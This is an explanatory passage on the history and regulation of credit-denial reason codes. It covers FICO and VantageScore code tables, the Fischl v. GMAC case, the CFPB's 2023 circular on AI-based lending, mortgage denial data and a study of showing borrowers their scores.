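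Models with more factors are harder to summarise. McBurnett and colleagues describe one Equifax research model with 30 factors and another with 56, and say that lenders usually report the top four or five. Suppose an applicant falls 3 points below the baseline on each of 20 factors. Any four of them would explain only 12 of the 60 points she lost, and the lender would have no basis in the scores for choosing which four to report. It is debatable whether all 20 factors count as principal reasons or none do.

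The lender could try to avoid this problem by combining related factors. If five of the 20 factors measured card debt in slightly different ways, together they would lower her score by 15 points, and card debt would become a clear first reason. But her main reason would then depend on how the lender grouped its factors, which is another choice she can't see.

Her letter would also look much like Luis's. Lenders list their reasons without saying how many points each one accounts for, so an applicant whose stated reasons cover 95 percent of the shortfall gets the same kind of short list as one whose reasons cover 20 percent.

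## How did score vendors build a shared list of reasons?

The first commercial scorecards had no shared list of reasons, because each card belonged to a single lender. Fair, Isaac and Company, now FICO, opened in California in 1956. *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit* (Poon, 2007) describes how the firm wrote to fifty large lenders offering to help them choose borrowers and got one reply, from a St. Louis finance company called American Investment. By 1958 Fair, Isaac had supplied American Investment with scorecards simple enough for clerks to look up an applicant's answers and add the points by hand.

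To build a custom scorecard, Fair, Isaac's analysts visited loan offices to photograph old files, and women working at home turned the handwritten records into numbers for a few cents per application. A card cost about $32,000 to develop and was valid only for that lender's customers, so the same person could have different odds of default at two lenders. But a lender with its own card could find its own reasons by looking at where an applicant had lost points, and many of the factors came from questions on its own application form.

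The credit bureaus were much older than scoring, and Kiviat (2019) traces the first to the late nineteenth century. For decades they sold facts about borrowers without analysing them, and Fair, Isaac at first treated their reports as a cost to avoid. A report cost two or three dollars, and one selling point of a scorecard was that some applicants could pass before the lender had to buy a report. The scorecards used only five items from the reports, including the age of the file and the number of inquiries.

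In the late 1970s Fair, Isaac had the idea of building scorecards from bureau data alone. Banks used the product, called PreScore, to choose who would get credit card offers in the mail. The home workers now copied reports line by line, which let analysts test hundreds of new factors, such as the highest percentage of the credit limit in use on any one card. Fair, Isaac tried to make one PreScore that worked with every bureau's data, but the bureaus recorded different things and some of their fields didn't match. It eventually built a separate general version for each bureau and installed it on the bureau's own computers.

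The general-purpose score came next. According to National Mortgage Professional's *Mortgage technology and beyond ... Power investing*, Fair, Isaac installed the first one at Equifax in 1989 under the name BEACON, and two years later all three national bureaus had a general-purpose score. Fair, Isaac had sold custom scorecards to nearly every important lender, and it persuaded those lenders to ask the bureaus for its version of the bureau score, though it had not invented the bureau score itself. When TRW, whose credit business later became Experian, tried to back out of the negotiations, its customers threatened to leave.

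The three bureaus held different data, so their formulas differed. Fair, Isaac scaled the results so that a given score meant the same risk at each bureau, which let lenders switch bureaus without learning a new scale. In 1995 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two large companies that buy home loans from lenders, decided that every mortgage application needed a FICO score, as Marketplace's *The history of credit score algorithms* recounts.

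### Buying the explanation with the score

A lender that buys a bureau score gets a number without the points behind it. Pasquale calls the formula "a trade secret, immune from scrutiny" in *The Credit Scoring Conundrum*. Yet the reasons a lender gives must relate to factors the system actually scored, and a loan officer can't work those out by reading the file.

So the lender needs the vendor to supply the reasons too. The Credit Scoring Site's *US FICO credit risk score reason codes*, a page by an independent critic of the industry, likewise notes that because the formula is secret, somebody has to tell the lender why the score is low. Reason codes do this while revealing little of the formula. If every letter gave the points lost on each factor, a competitor could in principle collect enough letters and credit files to reconstruct the scorecard, but four codes in order of importance would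 help it much less.

The switch to bureau scores also narrowed the subjects that reasons could cover. Employment, income and residence account for nine of the 23 reasons on the regulator's checklist, Form C-1. None of FICO's statements mentions them, because its scores use only the credit file. A lender that also considers income has to write its own reason for that, or take one from the checklist, and combine it with reasons in the vendor's wording.

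### What is in FICO's code tables

FICO's 2025 table has 143 reason statements, but its standard score uses only 34 of them, counting two wordings of code 10 as one. That score can return 32 of the 34 at Equifax, 29 at TransUnion and 28 at Experian. The table's other statements belong to specialised scores, such as those for car loans, and to alternative versions of the general score.

Some of those alternatives are more specific. The full table has eight statements for a recently opened account, including separate ones for car loans, store accounts and bank cards. The standard score uses only the general one, "Time since most recent account opening is too short". An applicant who has opened both a store card and a car loan can't tell from that sentence whether one mattered more.

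The table below lists some of the standard score's codes at each bureau, along with the codes from NextGen, an alternative version of the score that FICO developed around 2000. A "bank/national revolving account" is usually a bank credit card, and an installment loan has fixed payments, such as a car loan.

| Reason statement | Equifax | Experian | TransUnion | NextGen, all bureaus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
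| Too many inquiries last 12 months | 08 | 08 | 08 | T5 |
| Lack of recent installment loan information | 32 | 32 | 04 | F7 |
| Too many bank/national revolving accounts | 04 | 04 | none | T2 |
| Proportion of loan balances to loan amounts is too high | 33 | 33 | 03 | P9 |
| Too few bank/national revolving accounts | 03 | 03 | none | R4 |
| Too few accounts currently paid as agreed | 19 | 19 | 27 | R0 |
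| Date of last inquiry too recent | none | none | 19 | D1 |

Most codes match across the bureaus, which makes the exceptions easy to miss. If a bank switched from Experian to TransUnion but kept its old lookup table, it would misread code 04. TransUnion uses that code for applicants with no recent installment loan, but the bank would send them a normal-looking letter saying they had too many bank cards.

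NextGen fixed this by using the same code for the same reason at every bureau, but lenders were slow to adopt it. The Credit Scoring Site quotes a 2005 complaint from mortgage brokers that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had still not accepted NextGen about five years after FICO developed it. Consistent codes were of little use to lenders that couldn't sell their loans with NextGen scores.

The table has changed little since FICO (2013) published an earlier edition with 149 statements. Of those, 131 are unchanged. FICO dropped 18, mostly about mortgages, home-equity credit and property, and added 12. Two of the additions are slightly reworded versions of existing statements for particular bureaus. The other ten are for FICO Score 10 T, a newer model that uses changes in balances over time, and include "High number of monthly balance increases on bank rev/other rev accts".

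All 34 reasons in the standard score had the same code numbers in 2013. Their wording differs mainly in code 10, for using too much of one's card limits. In 2013 two of the bureaus wrote out "revolving accounts" and one used "rev accts". By 2025 two used the abbreviation. Newer models sometimes give an old number a new meaning. In 2013 code 61 meant that the value of an applicant's property was too low or unknown, and it now means that the applicant's card balances rose in too many months.

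FICO's advice on changing the wording of its reason statements has become more relaxed. In 2013 it told lenders that it had considered the concerns of the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, and thought the agencies were "likely to be satisfied" with the statements. It recommended consulting FICO and a lawyer before any change. A vendor can't grant a safe harbour, but this advice would have given a cautious bank good reason to leave the statements unchanged. The 2025 edition has no such reassurance and leaves changes to the lender's legal and compliance staff.

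The standard list also contains judgements that FICO doesn't explain. At Equifax and Experian, a person can have too many bank cards or too few, but at every bureau she can have too many accounts with consumer finance companies and never too few. These companies often lend to people whom banks turn away. The historian Josh Lauer, quoted by the American Historical Association, says that consumer data is now "coded in 'objective' numbers" that neutralise the open moralising of older credit reporting. "Too many consumer finance company accounts" fits that description quite well. It may be a sound statistical predictor, but the reader learns only that she has borrowed too often from a type of lender that counts against her.

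### VantageScore's plainer wording

VantageScore, which the three bureaus created in 2006 to compete with FICO, has rewritten its list much more freely. *All Reason Codes*, a page on its ReasonCode.org website, lists 165 reasons for each of its first two models, 71 for the third and 88 for the fourth. Rewriting the list can change what a code number means. In version 3.0, code 16 means that the total balance on a person's open accounts is too high, but in version 4.0 it means that the total of her credit limits and loan amounts is too low. Someone who looked up the wrong version could conclude that she had borrowed too much when the model had lowered her score for having too little credit.

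VantageScore admitted in *How to Be Inclusive…AND Transparent* (2022) that reason codes had historically been brief, full of jargon and "not all that informative". It had already rewritten the statements in plain English for version 3.0. For technical reasons, a statement can have only 77 characters, according to VantageScore's *New website helps consumers crack reason codes* (2020). One statement in version 3.0, "Balances on previously delinquent accounts are too high compared to loan ...", is exactly 77 characters long, which is presumably why "amounts" was shortened.

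The statements in version 4.0 are somewhat less plain. "You have too many accounts that were opened recently" in version 3.0 became "Too many accounts recently opened", which is word for word FICO's statement for code 09.

Because a letter has so little room, VantageScore puts longer explanations on its website. Many of them help. Under "Too many inquiries", for example, VantageScore says that inquiries typically lower a score by 10 to 20 points, and that it counts several inquiries for mortgages, car loans and major credit cards within 14 days as one. Other explanations are less specific than the statements they explain. VantageScore gives the same explanation for "Too high proportion of balances from bankcards" and "Balances on bankcards are too high", which is that the reader owes a lot on her cards in total. That could be false for a reader who gets the first statement, because someone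 who owes $200 on one card and nothing anywhere else has all of her debt on cards but doesn't owe much.

The explanation for "Delinquent or derogatory bankcard" says that keeping accounts open, active and in good standing can help the reader's score, but it doesn't mention the late payment.

### From lenders' files to consumers' hands

Throughout the 1990s, rejected applicants could read reasons taken from the codes, but the score was meant for lenders. In February 2000, the online mortgage lender E-Loan announced that it would show consumers their FICO scores. InternetNews' *Credit Where Credit's Due* reports that Fair, Isaac was furious and cut off the supply of scores.

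Fair, Isaac could not resist disclosing scores to consumers for long. Mortgage brokers were already blaming FICO scores when they told clients that a lender had refused them (Poon, 2012, *What Lenders See*). California passed a law on score disclosure in 2000, and federal rules looked likely to follow. Fair, Isaac responded by opening a website where people could pay to see their scores, and it advertised the site during the Super Bowl in January 2003.

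Later that year, Congress passed a national rule in the Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act (FACT Act). It gave consumers the right to ask a bureau for a score and its key factors, which are for most purposes the vendor's reason codes. It also required mortgage lenders to give the score and factors to people applying for loans on homes with up to four units, including applicants they approved. FICO's full list of codes was still hard to find. The Credit Scoring Site dates the first edition that FICO put on the web to June 2009. Until then, FICO's consumer website had a looser list of about 20 items, where "Too many inquiries last 12 months" appeared as just the number of recent inquiries.

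The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 went further. From July 21, 2011, a lender that used a score in refusing someone had to put the score and its key factors in the adverse action notice without being asked. FICO's *Preparing for new score disclosure regulations in July* credits the provision to Senator Mark Udall and notes that it also covered risk-based pricing notices, which lenders send to customers they approve on worse terms than many others get. The codes now reached borrowers as well as people who had been turned down.

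Some lenders worried that customers would call them with questions about the score that they couldn't answer. The Federal Reserve Board added to its sample forms an optional sentence directing such questions to whoever supplied the score, according to the Federal Register notice. The worry was reasonable, since VantageScore's own research found that the codes sometimes baffled even lenders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New website may help explain reasons for low credit score* (2014).

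The 2003 law also created the exception for inquiries, which can add a fifth factor to the usual four. In 2011 several lenders asked the Board to drop this exception. They argued that if inquiries weren't among the top four factors, their effect was marginal and mentioning them might confuse people. The Board replied that the statute required it.

The two vendors handle the exception differently. FICO created no new code for it, so a person who lost very few points for inquiries can get the same statement, "Too many inquiries last 12 months", as someone whose main problem was inquiries. Only its place at the end of the list suggests that it matters less. VantageScore has a separate code, 84, for cases in which inquiries counted but the drop "was not significant". In version 3.0, the statement included that qualification. In version 4.0, the letter includes only "Number of inquiries was a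 factor in determining the score", and the reader has to visit the website to learn that inquiries had little effect.

### What became cheaper and what became harder to change

Shared scores let a lender give reasons without paying for its own model. Poon points out that general bureau scorecards also served lenders that were too small to afford a model or too new to have enough records to build one. The reasons came with the score, ready to print, so a small credit union could send reasons from the same kind of statistical model a national bank used, although it employed nobody who could have built one.

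A common list also made public guides possible. Nobody could have written a useful guide to hundreds of private scorecards, but one website can cover every VantageScore code, and a person refused by two lenders can check whether both gave the same reasons. Volunteers have done some of this work for FICO scores. FICO's consumer website, myFICO, replaces the official statements with friendlier ones, which are hard to match to the wording in a lender's letter. A user called iv set out the two versions side by side in a post on the site's forum, *Reason code/statement concordance chart*.

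These guides explain the codes but not the formula behind the score. In the Center for Public Integrity's *Debt Deception?* (2011), Ed Mierzwinski of the U.S. Public Interest Research Group, a consumer organisation, complained about the score that "nobody knows what it's derived from". By then FICO's list of reasons had been online for about two years. Readers could learn from it that recent inquiries and high balances count against them, but not by how much.

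Once thousands of lenders had built a list into their software, even small changes to it became awkward. TransUnion updates a master table of reason codes every quarter for lenders to load into their systems. When it lengthened one field in that table from 20 to 25 characters, it suggested that lenders adjust their import software. Rewriting the sentences would be a bigger job, since many lenders would want their lawyers to read them again. An analyst at Citibank told Poon that the FICO score had hardly changed from its first concepts because "bankers hate change". VantageScore did rewrite its list, but it did so when it released new models, which lenders had to install anyway.

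The vendor therefore decides how much detail most applicants get. Code 01, "Amount owed on accounts is too high", has had the same number and wording at all three bureaus since at least 2013. It doesn't specify an account or an amount. A lender could add the applicant's balances from the credit report it has already bought, but it could not tell her how far to reduce them, because that depends on the scoring formula.

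## How did specific reasons turn into boilerplate?

Some of the stock reasons were vague from the start. In May 1979 the Justice Department obtained a consent judgment that barred the retailer Montgomery Ward from giving "insufficient credit references" as a reason without stating how the references were insufficient (recounted in *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation*, 5th Cir. 1983). That phrase was on the Federal Reserve Board's sample form. Taylor wrote the following year that rejected applicants had complained about it because it left them to guess what would count as sufficient.

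The Board also had doubts about the form. In its 1979 proceeding on credit scoring, it asked when lenders that used scores could rely on the sample form, whose printed reasons might not match the factors they scored. The rule it adopted took effect in April 1983, and the CFPB keeps a nearly identical version in the regulation's appendix. If the form doesn't list the factor a lender used, the lender may not tick the closest reason. For example, a lender that considers references only from banks must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

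The difference matters to the applicant because someone with three finance company accounts who reads "insufficient credit references" might open a fourth, which this lender would ignore. The lender still doesn't have to explain what was wrong with the factor, though naming a factor and explaining it are sometimes hard to separate.

### Terry Fischl's car loan

The best-known case on the sample form began on September 27, 1980, when Terry Fischl applied at a New Orleans dealership to borrow $12,000 toward a $15,000 BMW. The dealer phoned the application in to General Motors Acceptance Corporation (GMAC), the carmaker's lending arm. Fischl was 27, owned his home and earned about $4,000 a month from two sales jobs. GMAC ordered a credit report, which gave him top ratings on several accounts. But the report mistakenly listed one of his current jobs as a past one and recorded a Sears account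 in good standing as only an inquiry.

GMAC's credit supervisor decided that Fischl's credit history was too short and too thin, with no record of keeping up monthly payments as large as the BMW would require. Fischl was paying $564.80 a month on his mortgage, probably more than the car payments would have been, but GMAC's method did not count mortgage payments.

The form letter Fischl received on October 3 mentioned none of this. It gave the reason as "credit references are insufficient". In the section about information from outside sources, GMAC had marked "disclosure inapplicable", although it had used the credit report. Fischl got a copy of the report that day and phoned GMAC, whose staff gave him more specific reasons. Soon afterwards, a local bank lent him the $12,000 at a lower interest rate than GMAC had offered.

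Fischl sued, and the trial court ruled that the safe harbour protected GMAC because the reason in its letter was similar to one on the Board's checklist. In June 1983 the Fifth Circuit reversed the decision and called GMAC's "perfunctory reliance" on the checklist "manifestly inappropriate".

The appeals court thought that the Board's phrase, "insufficient credit references", suggested too few references, while GMAC's version suggested that something was wrong with them. Most applicants would probably read the two phrases the same way.

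The other argument was stronger. Even if the phrases meant the same thing, Fischl could not tell from the letter what GMAC wanted. A GMAC employee had admitted at trial that the description could cover "many things." Fischl therefore couldn't improve his application, correct mistakes in his record or guard against discrimination, which were the purposes Congress had given for requiring reasons. The later phone calls did not fix this because GMAC owed him the reasons in writing.

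The court also held that GMAC should have told Fischl it had used his credit report. The trial judge had excused the company because nothing in the report was unfavourable, and GMAC had refused Fischl for what the report lacked. The appeals court said a lender must disclose its use of a report whenever its contents contribute to a refusal, even if they are all favourable. It sent the case back to the trial court to consider damages.

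A cautious lender could draw opposite lessons from *Fischl*. The court's stronger argument supports writing a specific reason for each applicant. But the court also faulted GMAC for departing slightly from the Board's wording, which gives a lender reason to copy the form exactly.

The current Form C-1 has separate boxes for an "insufficient number" of credit references and an "unacceptable type", which roughly match the two meanings the court distinguished. Neither would have been right for Fischl. "Limited credit experience" would have come closer, but he still wouldn't have learned that GMAC was looking for a record of larger payments.

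### Why lenders kept the stock phrases

The safe harbour encouraged lenders to copy the Board's wording, because a lender that wrote its own took on the legal risk while the applicant got most of the benefit. *Fischl* limited the protection, but GMAC had already persuaded one federal judge that a phrase close to the Board's was good enough.

Even small departures from a form can worry lenders. When regulators added an optional line telling applicants whom to contact about their scores, they had to state in the appendix that lenders could use it or leave it out "without losing the safe harbor".

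Reasons can also stay on printed forms after people have forgotten what they were for. BankersOnline's *Examples for Statement of Credit Denial/Changes* (2013), a question-and-answer page on a compliance website for bankers, answers a reader who asked about a line on a denial form. The line says that the lender does not grant credit to any applicant "on the terms and conditions you have requested". The site suggested that it could apply to a request for a 50-year mortgage, a 10-year car loan or an interest rate of 2 percent. The Board's 1976 draft form had a similar reason and the current Form C-1 does not, but the sentence was still on lenders' forms.

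Cost is another reason for stock wording. In 1981 a Board survey found that written notices were the largest recurring cost of Regulation B. A lender can save money on every letter if software or a clerk with a checklist can produce the reasons without anyone rereading the file.

That saving matters more for credit cards than for mortgages. García and Garriga (2026), in *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial Using Public Data*, count 526,127 home purchase applications that lenders denied in 2024. Spending five extra minutes on each letter would take loan officers about 44,000 hours, or a year's full-time work for roughly 21 people nationwide. The industry could easily afford that, so staff time alone can't explain generic reasons in mortgage lending. It is a better explanation for credit cards, where software makes many of the decisions and five minutes of an employee's time might cost more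 than the rest of the process. Any lender, though, also has to get a new sentence approved by its lawyers and added to its software.

When a lender buys a score, the vendor's wording can reach the applicant without the lender revising it. The CFPB's sample forms have a space under the words "Key factors that adversely affected your credit score", and the credit bureau sends statements that fit in that space.

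An employee who rewrote one of these statements without knowing the formula could easily make it wrong, so leaving it alone is safer. This explains how vendor wording can pass through unchanged, but it's hard to tell how often that happens because lenders don't publish the letters they send applicants.

Finally, lenders use one statement to cover many factors. An Equifax research model has 56 factors, while Form C-1 has 23 printed reasons, only nine of which concern the applicant's credit record. A lender that used such a model with the form would need a table assigning each factor to a reason. When the lender added a factor to the model, the quickest way to update the table would be to assign that factor an existing reason.

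Combining similar reasons is sometimes fine, since applicants don't need five versions of the same reason about card debt. But if a lender gives the same reason to one applicant with a short credit history and another who has never had a large loan, neither knows what to do. GMAC's phrase covered both problems, and GMAC was using human judgment rather than a model with dozens of variables.

### The 2023 circular

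The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) applied the closest-box rule to lenders that use artificial intelligence or other complex models. Circulars are policy statements for the agencies and state officials who enforce consumer finance law. In this one, the CFPB said that such lenders may not rely on the sample checklist when the printed reasons do not accurately or specifically identify their actual reasons. It added that lenders generally may not use broad or vague reasons that obscure the real ones.

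The CFPB's main examples involve folding the factor a model used into a different reason. Suppose a model rejects an applicant because of their profession, and the lender gives the reason as "insufficient projected income". The lender may believe that profession matters because it predicts future earnings, but the CFPB thought that giving this reason would probably break the law. An applicant who read it might send in proof of a raise, which would not change the factor the model had used.

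The other example is a lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops or what she buys. The CFPB thought "purchasing history" would probably be too vague a reason, and that the lender would likely have to give details such as the type of shop, its location or the goods she bought. It cited a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that a card company, CompuCredit, limited customers' credit based partly on their spending at places like pawn shops and night clubs.

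The CFPB also said, though only in a footnote to the circular, that similar principles apply to the vendor's part of the letter, the key factors behind a credit score. On that view, a lender can't assume a vague or inaccurate statement is acceptable just because a vendor wrote it.

Two lawyers at Covington & Burling objected within a month. In *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law*, Mogilnicki and Stein (2023) accepted the closest-box rule, which they noted was decades old, but thought the CFPB had gone beyond it. In their view, requiring details about a customer's purchases would in effect force the lender to explain how or why her purchasing history counted against her, which lenders need not do under the official commentary.

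Their reading of the shopping example seems too broad. "Length of residence", the commentary's example of an acceptable reason, names the factor the lender scored and omits only what was wrong with it. If a model scored spending at pawn shops, "purchases at pawn shops" would likewise name the factor without explaining why it matters. "Purchasing history" is more like "insufficient credit references" from a lender that looks only at bank references, because both name a category that contains the factor.

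Mogilnicki and Stein had a better argument about the level of detail. The circular said specificity was "particularly important" for complex algorithms, because people may not expect a lender to use data outside their credit files. The lawyers pointed out that the commentary sets no higher standard for surprising factors. It only requires lenders to give the actual reason, even if it is unexpected, like "age of automobile". The CFPB itself had said in a 2022 circular that the duty was the same for complex and conventional methods.

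Neither side settled what counts as a single factor. Suppose a company combines hundreds of kinds of purchases into an index and sells it to a lender, whose model uses only the index. The lender could argue that "purchasing history" is what it scored. The customer would reply that the index combines more specific facts, one of which hurt her score. The closest-box rule works well when the lender knows what its factors are, but it doesn't specify how far the lender must break them down.

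The lawyers also complained that the CFPB was hostile to new technology and had issued the circular without asking for public comment. They warned that the next administration could easily rescind guidance issued this way. The CFPB has since withdrawn the circular, but the closest-box rule remains in the appendix.

### What the mortgage data show

Mortgage data provide the best public evidence on the reasons lenders give for denying credit. Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, most mortgage lenders report their applications to the government, along with up to four reasons for each denial. They choose from eight standard reasons or write their own under "Other". The 2025 data cover 4,782 institutions, according to the FFIEC (2026), a council of federal financial regulators.

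The most common reason lenders gave for denying home purchase loans in 2025 was the debt-to-income ratio, the share of monthly income that goes to debt payments including the new mortgage. *A Stagnant Mortgage Market- A Shrinking CRA* (Richardson, 2026), published by the National Community Reinvestment Coalition, a network of community groups, reports that lenders cited it in 42 percent of denials, up from 35 percent in 2021. They cited insufficient cash for the down payment and closing costs in another 12 percent, up from 8 percent.

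The share of denials attributed to debt-to-income ratio also varies by type of lender. In 2025 it was 47 percent for credit unions, 43 percent for banks and 29 percent for independent mortgage companies, according to ACUMA (2026), a trade association for credit unions that make mortgages.

Most mortgage denials come with only one reason. *Lender-reported reasons for mortgage denials don’t explain racial disparities* (Horowitz, Ky and Starling, Minneapolis Fed, 2024) uses confidential data on conventional home loans from 2018 to 2021. About 85 percent of the denied applications had a single reason, and only 0.3 percent had the maximum of four. The most common reasons were insufficient collateral, at 22.8 percent of denials, and an incomplete application, at 21.2 percent. Debt-to-income accounted for only 14.1 percent, probably because the sample was limited to applications that met the underwriting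 requirements of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which excluded many people with very high debts.

Many rejected applicants really do have too much debt, so lenders who often tick "debt-to-income ratio" aren't necessarily doing it out of habit. Nearly half of the applicants denied in 2025 had ratios above 50 percent, according to Richardson. Lenders also have only eight standard reasons to choose from, so some were bound to be common.

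Lenders also treat that level as a boundary. García and Garriga found that denial rates stay at about 8 to 10 percent for ratios between 20 and 50 percent, then jump by 15 to 17 percentage points at 50 percent. Lenders deny more than 80 percent of applications with ratios above 60 percent.

Rising interest rates pushed many applicants over the debt-to-income boundary. García and Garriga describe a borrower who earns $6,000 a month, already pays $500 a month on other debts and wants a $400,000 mortgage. Her ratio is 36.4 percent at 3 percent interest and 52.7 percent at 7 percent. The median mortgage rate rose from 3.00 percent in 2021 to 6.62 percent in 2024. Over the same period, the share of denials in which lenders listed debt-to-income first rose from 30.7 to 35.0 percent. If lenders had been listing it regardless of the facts, we would not expect that share to rise with interest rates.

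### A test for boilerplate

To tell boilerplate from a common problem, one can check whether a reason depends on the facts. The check compares how often a lender gives the reason to rejected applicants who have the problem with how often it gives the reason to those who don't:

L = P(reason given | problem present) ÷ P(reason given | problem absent)

If L is close to 1, the reader learns almost nothing from the reason about whether she has the problem. She learns more as L rises above 1. In the invented example below, two lenders each reject 100 people, and each gives 42 of them debt-to-income as a reason.

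| | Given to the 48 people with ratios above 50% | Given to the 52 people with lower ratios | Total | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender A | 40 | 2 | 42 | About 22 |
| Lender B | 20 | 22 | 42 | About 1 |

Total figures like Richardson's would look the same for both lenders, but only Lender B's reason is boilerplate.

The public mortgage files contain the ratio, the reasons and an identifier for each lender, so anyone could run this test on individual lenders. The results would need careful interpretation because small lenders often leave out the ratio and some government-backed loan programs are more flexible about debt. The test would be harder for credit history because the public files don't include credit scores.

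Horowitz and colleagues did a similar analysis with the confidential data, which include credit scores. Among rejected applicants with similar incomes, credit scores, debt-to-income ratios, loan amounts and loan-to-value ratios, Black applicants were 2.5 percentage points more likely than White applicants to have debt-to-income listed as a reason, and Latino applicants were 0.6 points more likely. So the reason depended on something besides the recorded ratio. The researchers found no large difference between Black and White applicants in the mix of housing debt and other debt, which lenders might reasonably consider. These results don't prove that any particular reason was false, since lenders also see details that aren't in the data.

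The clearest boilerplate was under "Other", where lenders are supposed to describe a reason that isn't on the list. Lenders used it in 15.5 percent of denials, and more than 28 percent of their descriptions contained at least one of the words "requested", "credit" and "terms", often in a version of the sentence that had puzzled the BankersOnline reader. The sample included only standard 30-year mortgages, so none of these applicants had asked for a 50-year loan. Some may have wanted an unusually low interest rate, but it is hard to believe that so many did.

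A reason can pass the test and still be too vague. If GMAC had written "credit references are insufficient" only to people with some weakness in their credit history, L would have been high, but Fischl would still have had to guess what the problem was. To catch this, an examiner would have to check how much the problems differed among people who received the same sentence. That requires the lender's files, because the mortgage data record only the category, not the facts the lender based it on.

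## Do the notices help the people who receive them?

Congress wanted the stated reasons to teach applicants, help them correct errors and deter discrimination. The evidence is strongest on teaching. A large experiment found that borrowers paid late less often after their lender began emailing them that they could view their credit scores, which came with two reason codes. But the lender had not recently refused these borrowers credit, and the researchers could not separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the score. Work on the other two purposes consists more of argument than of measurement.

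### The Sallie Mae experiment

In June 2015 Sallie Mae, a student loan company, began letting its borrowers see their FICO scores free on its website. Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2019), in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, used the launch to run a randomised experiment on 406,994 borrowers. About 90 percent got a quarterly email saying their score was ready, and the rest, the control group, got no emails. Both groups could log in and see their scores. The web page showed the score, the range of possible scores and two reason codes.

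The borrowers' average age was 25 and their average score was 674. Fewer than half of those on the mailing list opened even one email in the first year. By the end of that year, 21.4 percent of those on the list had viewed the page, compared with 12.3 percent of the control group. The table gives the main results, which exclude about 37,000 borrowers who got only the first three emails.

| Outcome after one year | Control group | Effect of sending the emails | Estimated effect of viewing the page |
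|---|---|---|---|
| At least one account 30 or more days late in the past six months | 17.5% | 0.7 percentage points lower | 9.0 percentage points lower |
| Average FICO score | 676 | 0.7 points higher | 8.2 points higher |
| Score of at least 620 | 82.2% | 0.4 percentage points higher | 5.1 percentage points higher |

The last column is an estimate for people who viewed the page only because of the emails, about 8 percent of the mailing list. If the emails worked only by getting people to look at the page, a fall of 0.73 percentage points across the whole list means a fall of about 9 points in this group (0.73 ÷ 0.081).

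That assumption could be wrong, because an email from a lender might remind people to pay their bills even if they never log in. Two results count against this reminder effect. Borrowers who stopped getting emails after three quarters were doing about as well a year later as those who still got them, and adding a message about the consequences of a low score made no difference.

Late payments fell by 3.2 percentage points among borrowers who started with scores between 600 and 638, but by an average of 0.4 percentage points among everyone else. By the end of the second year, the overall effect on late payments was no longer statistically significant, though most of the gain in scores remained.

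Sallie Mae also surveyed the borrowers, and 3,511 of them answered. Those on the mailing list were 7.1 percentage points more likely to know roughly what their score was, and less likely to overestimate it. They were no better at telling good credit habits from bad ones, probably because most people already could. More than 90 percent of the control group gave the right answer for all but one of the habits. So the borrowers seem mostly to have learned that their scores were lower than they thought, rather than how to raise them.

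### Did the reasons matter?

Homonoff and colleagues tested whether the reason codes had contributed. At the start, 34 percent of borrowers had a code about late payments. The emails reduced late payments by an estimated 1.1 percentage points in that group and 0.55 points among everyone else, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, since people who get that code have usually paid late and have more room to improve.

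Late payments also fell among borrowers whose codes, such as "Length of time accounts have been established", gave them nothing to act on, although that estimate was less certain. The emails had no significant effect on how much of their card limits people used, even though debt was one of the most common subjects of the codes.

The reasons probably weren't the whole explanation, then, but they may have helped. To find out, researchers would have to show some people a score alone and others a score with reasons. Homonoff and colleagues couldn't do this because FICO's program required lenders to show both.

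It's also unclear how far the results apply to someone like Dana Reyes, who gets a single letter she didn't ask for, telling her that the bank has turned her down. She might read it more carefully than a student reads a routine email, or she might throw it away in annoyance.

Studies of refusal explanations often ask what people like, which is easier to measure than what they do. In *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, Singh, Dourish and colleagues (2021) asked 54 people online to play a loan officer in 15 invented cases and rank three ways of explaining each decision. One explanation gave only a target, such as an income above $42,000. Another recommended a general step, such as reducing total debt, and the third a specific step, such as paying off a car loan. Participants ranked the specific step first about half the time, and each of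 the other two about a quarter of the time.

Many people apparently want more direct advice than a reason code gives. But the participants weren't real applicants, nobody acted on the advice, and none of the options was a bare reason like "Length of employment". So we can't tell from the study whether Dana would do better with advice than with her four codes. In 2019, Barocas and colleagues called for research on what people do after they receive such explanations, including long-term data on how rejected applicants eventually got approved.

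### Four assumptions behind a short list

An applicant can understand her letter and still gain nothing by acting on it. Barocas and colleagues identify four assumptions that must hold for a short list of reasons to be useful. They apply these assumptions both to the reasons credit law requires and to counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have reversed the decision, such as earning $5,000 more.

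One assumption is that each factor corresponds to a clear action. Suppose an applicant has two credit cards, each with a $5,000 limit, and owes $4,000 on one and nothing on the other. She reads "Too many bank/national revolving accounts" and cancels the card she isn't using. Her debt hasn't changed, but her total limit has halved, so her utilisation, which is another factor, worsens from 40 percent to 80 percent. Barocas and colleagues give a similar example in which someone takes a better-paid job to raise his income, which resets his length of employment. If the letter didn't mention length of employment, he may not know that it counted.

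Short lists also rely on the assumption that the data can show how different factors compare. In one lender's data, an extra $5,000 of income might be equivalent to another year in a job, while in a competitor's the figure might be $10,000, so the two lenders could give the same applicant different reasons. Neither figure measures how hard the change would be for the applicant. On Luis Ortega's scorecard, 25 points for utilisation count as much as 25 points for length of history. If he has savings, he might be able to gain the utilisation points in a month, but he can only wait for the history points. Someone with no savings might find waiting easier.

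Another assumption is that the applicant can treat her credit application separately from the rest of her life. A worker who reads "Length of employment" could improve his chances by staying in his job, but that would be bad advice if he has a job offer with much better health insurance. The lender doesn't know about the offer. Barocas and colleagues point out that the lender could give better advice if it collected more personal information, but then the applicant would have to give up privacy to get a useful letter.

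The last assumption is that the model stays the same, responds to each factor in a consistent direction and produces a simple yes or no. Lenders regularly retrain their models, so an applicant who spends a year paying down her cards may face a different formula when she reapplies. A model might also score people with two to four years in a job higher than those with five or more, in which case she can't tell from the reason "Length of employment" whether to stay or leave. Lenders also set interest rates, so an applicant who follows the advice might qualify only for an expensive loan that she doesn't want.

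How serious these problems are depends on the reason given. If the reason is that the bank could not verify Dana's income, she can send a payslip, and none of the four assumptions is likely to cause her much trouble.

### Correcting errors

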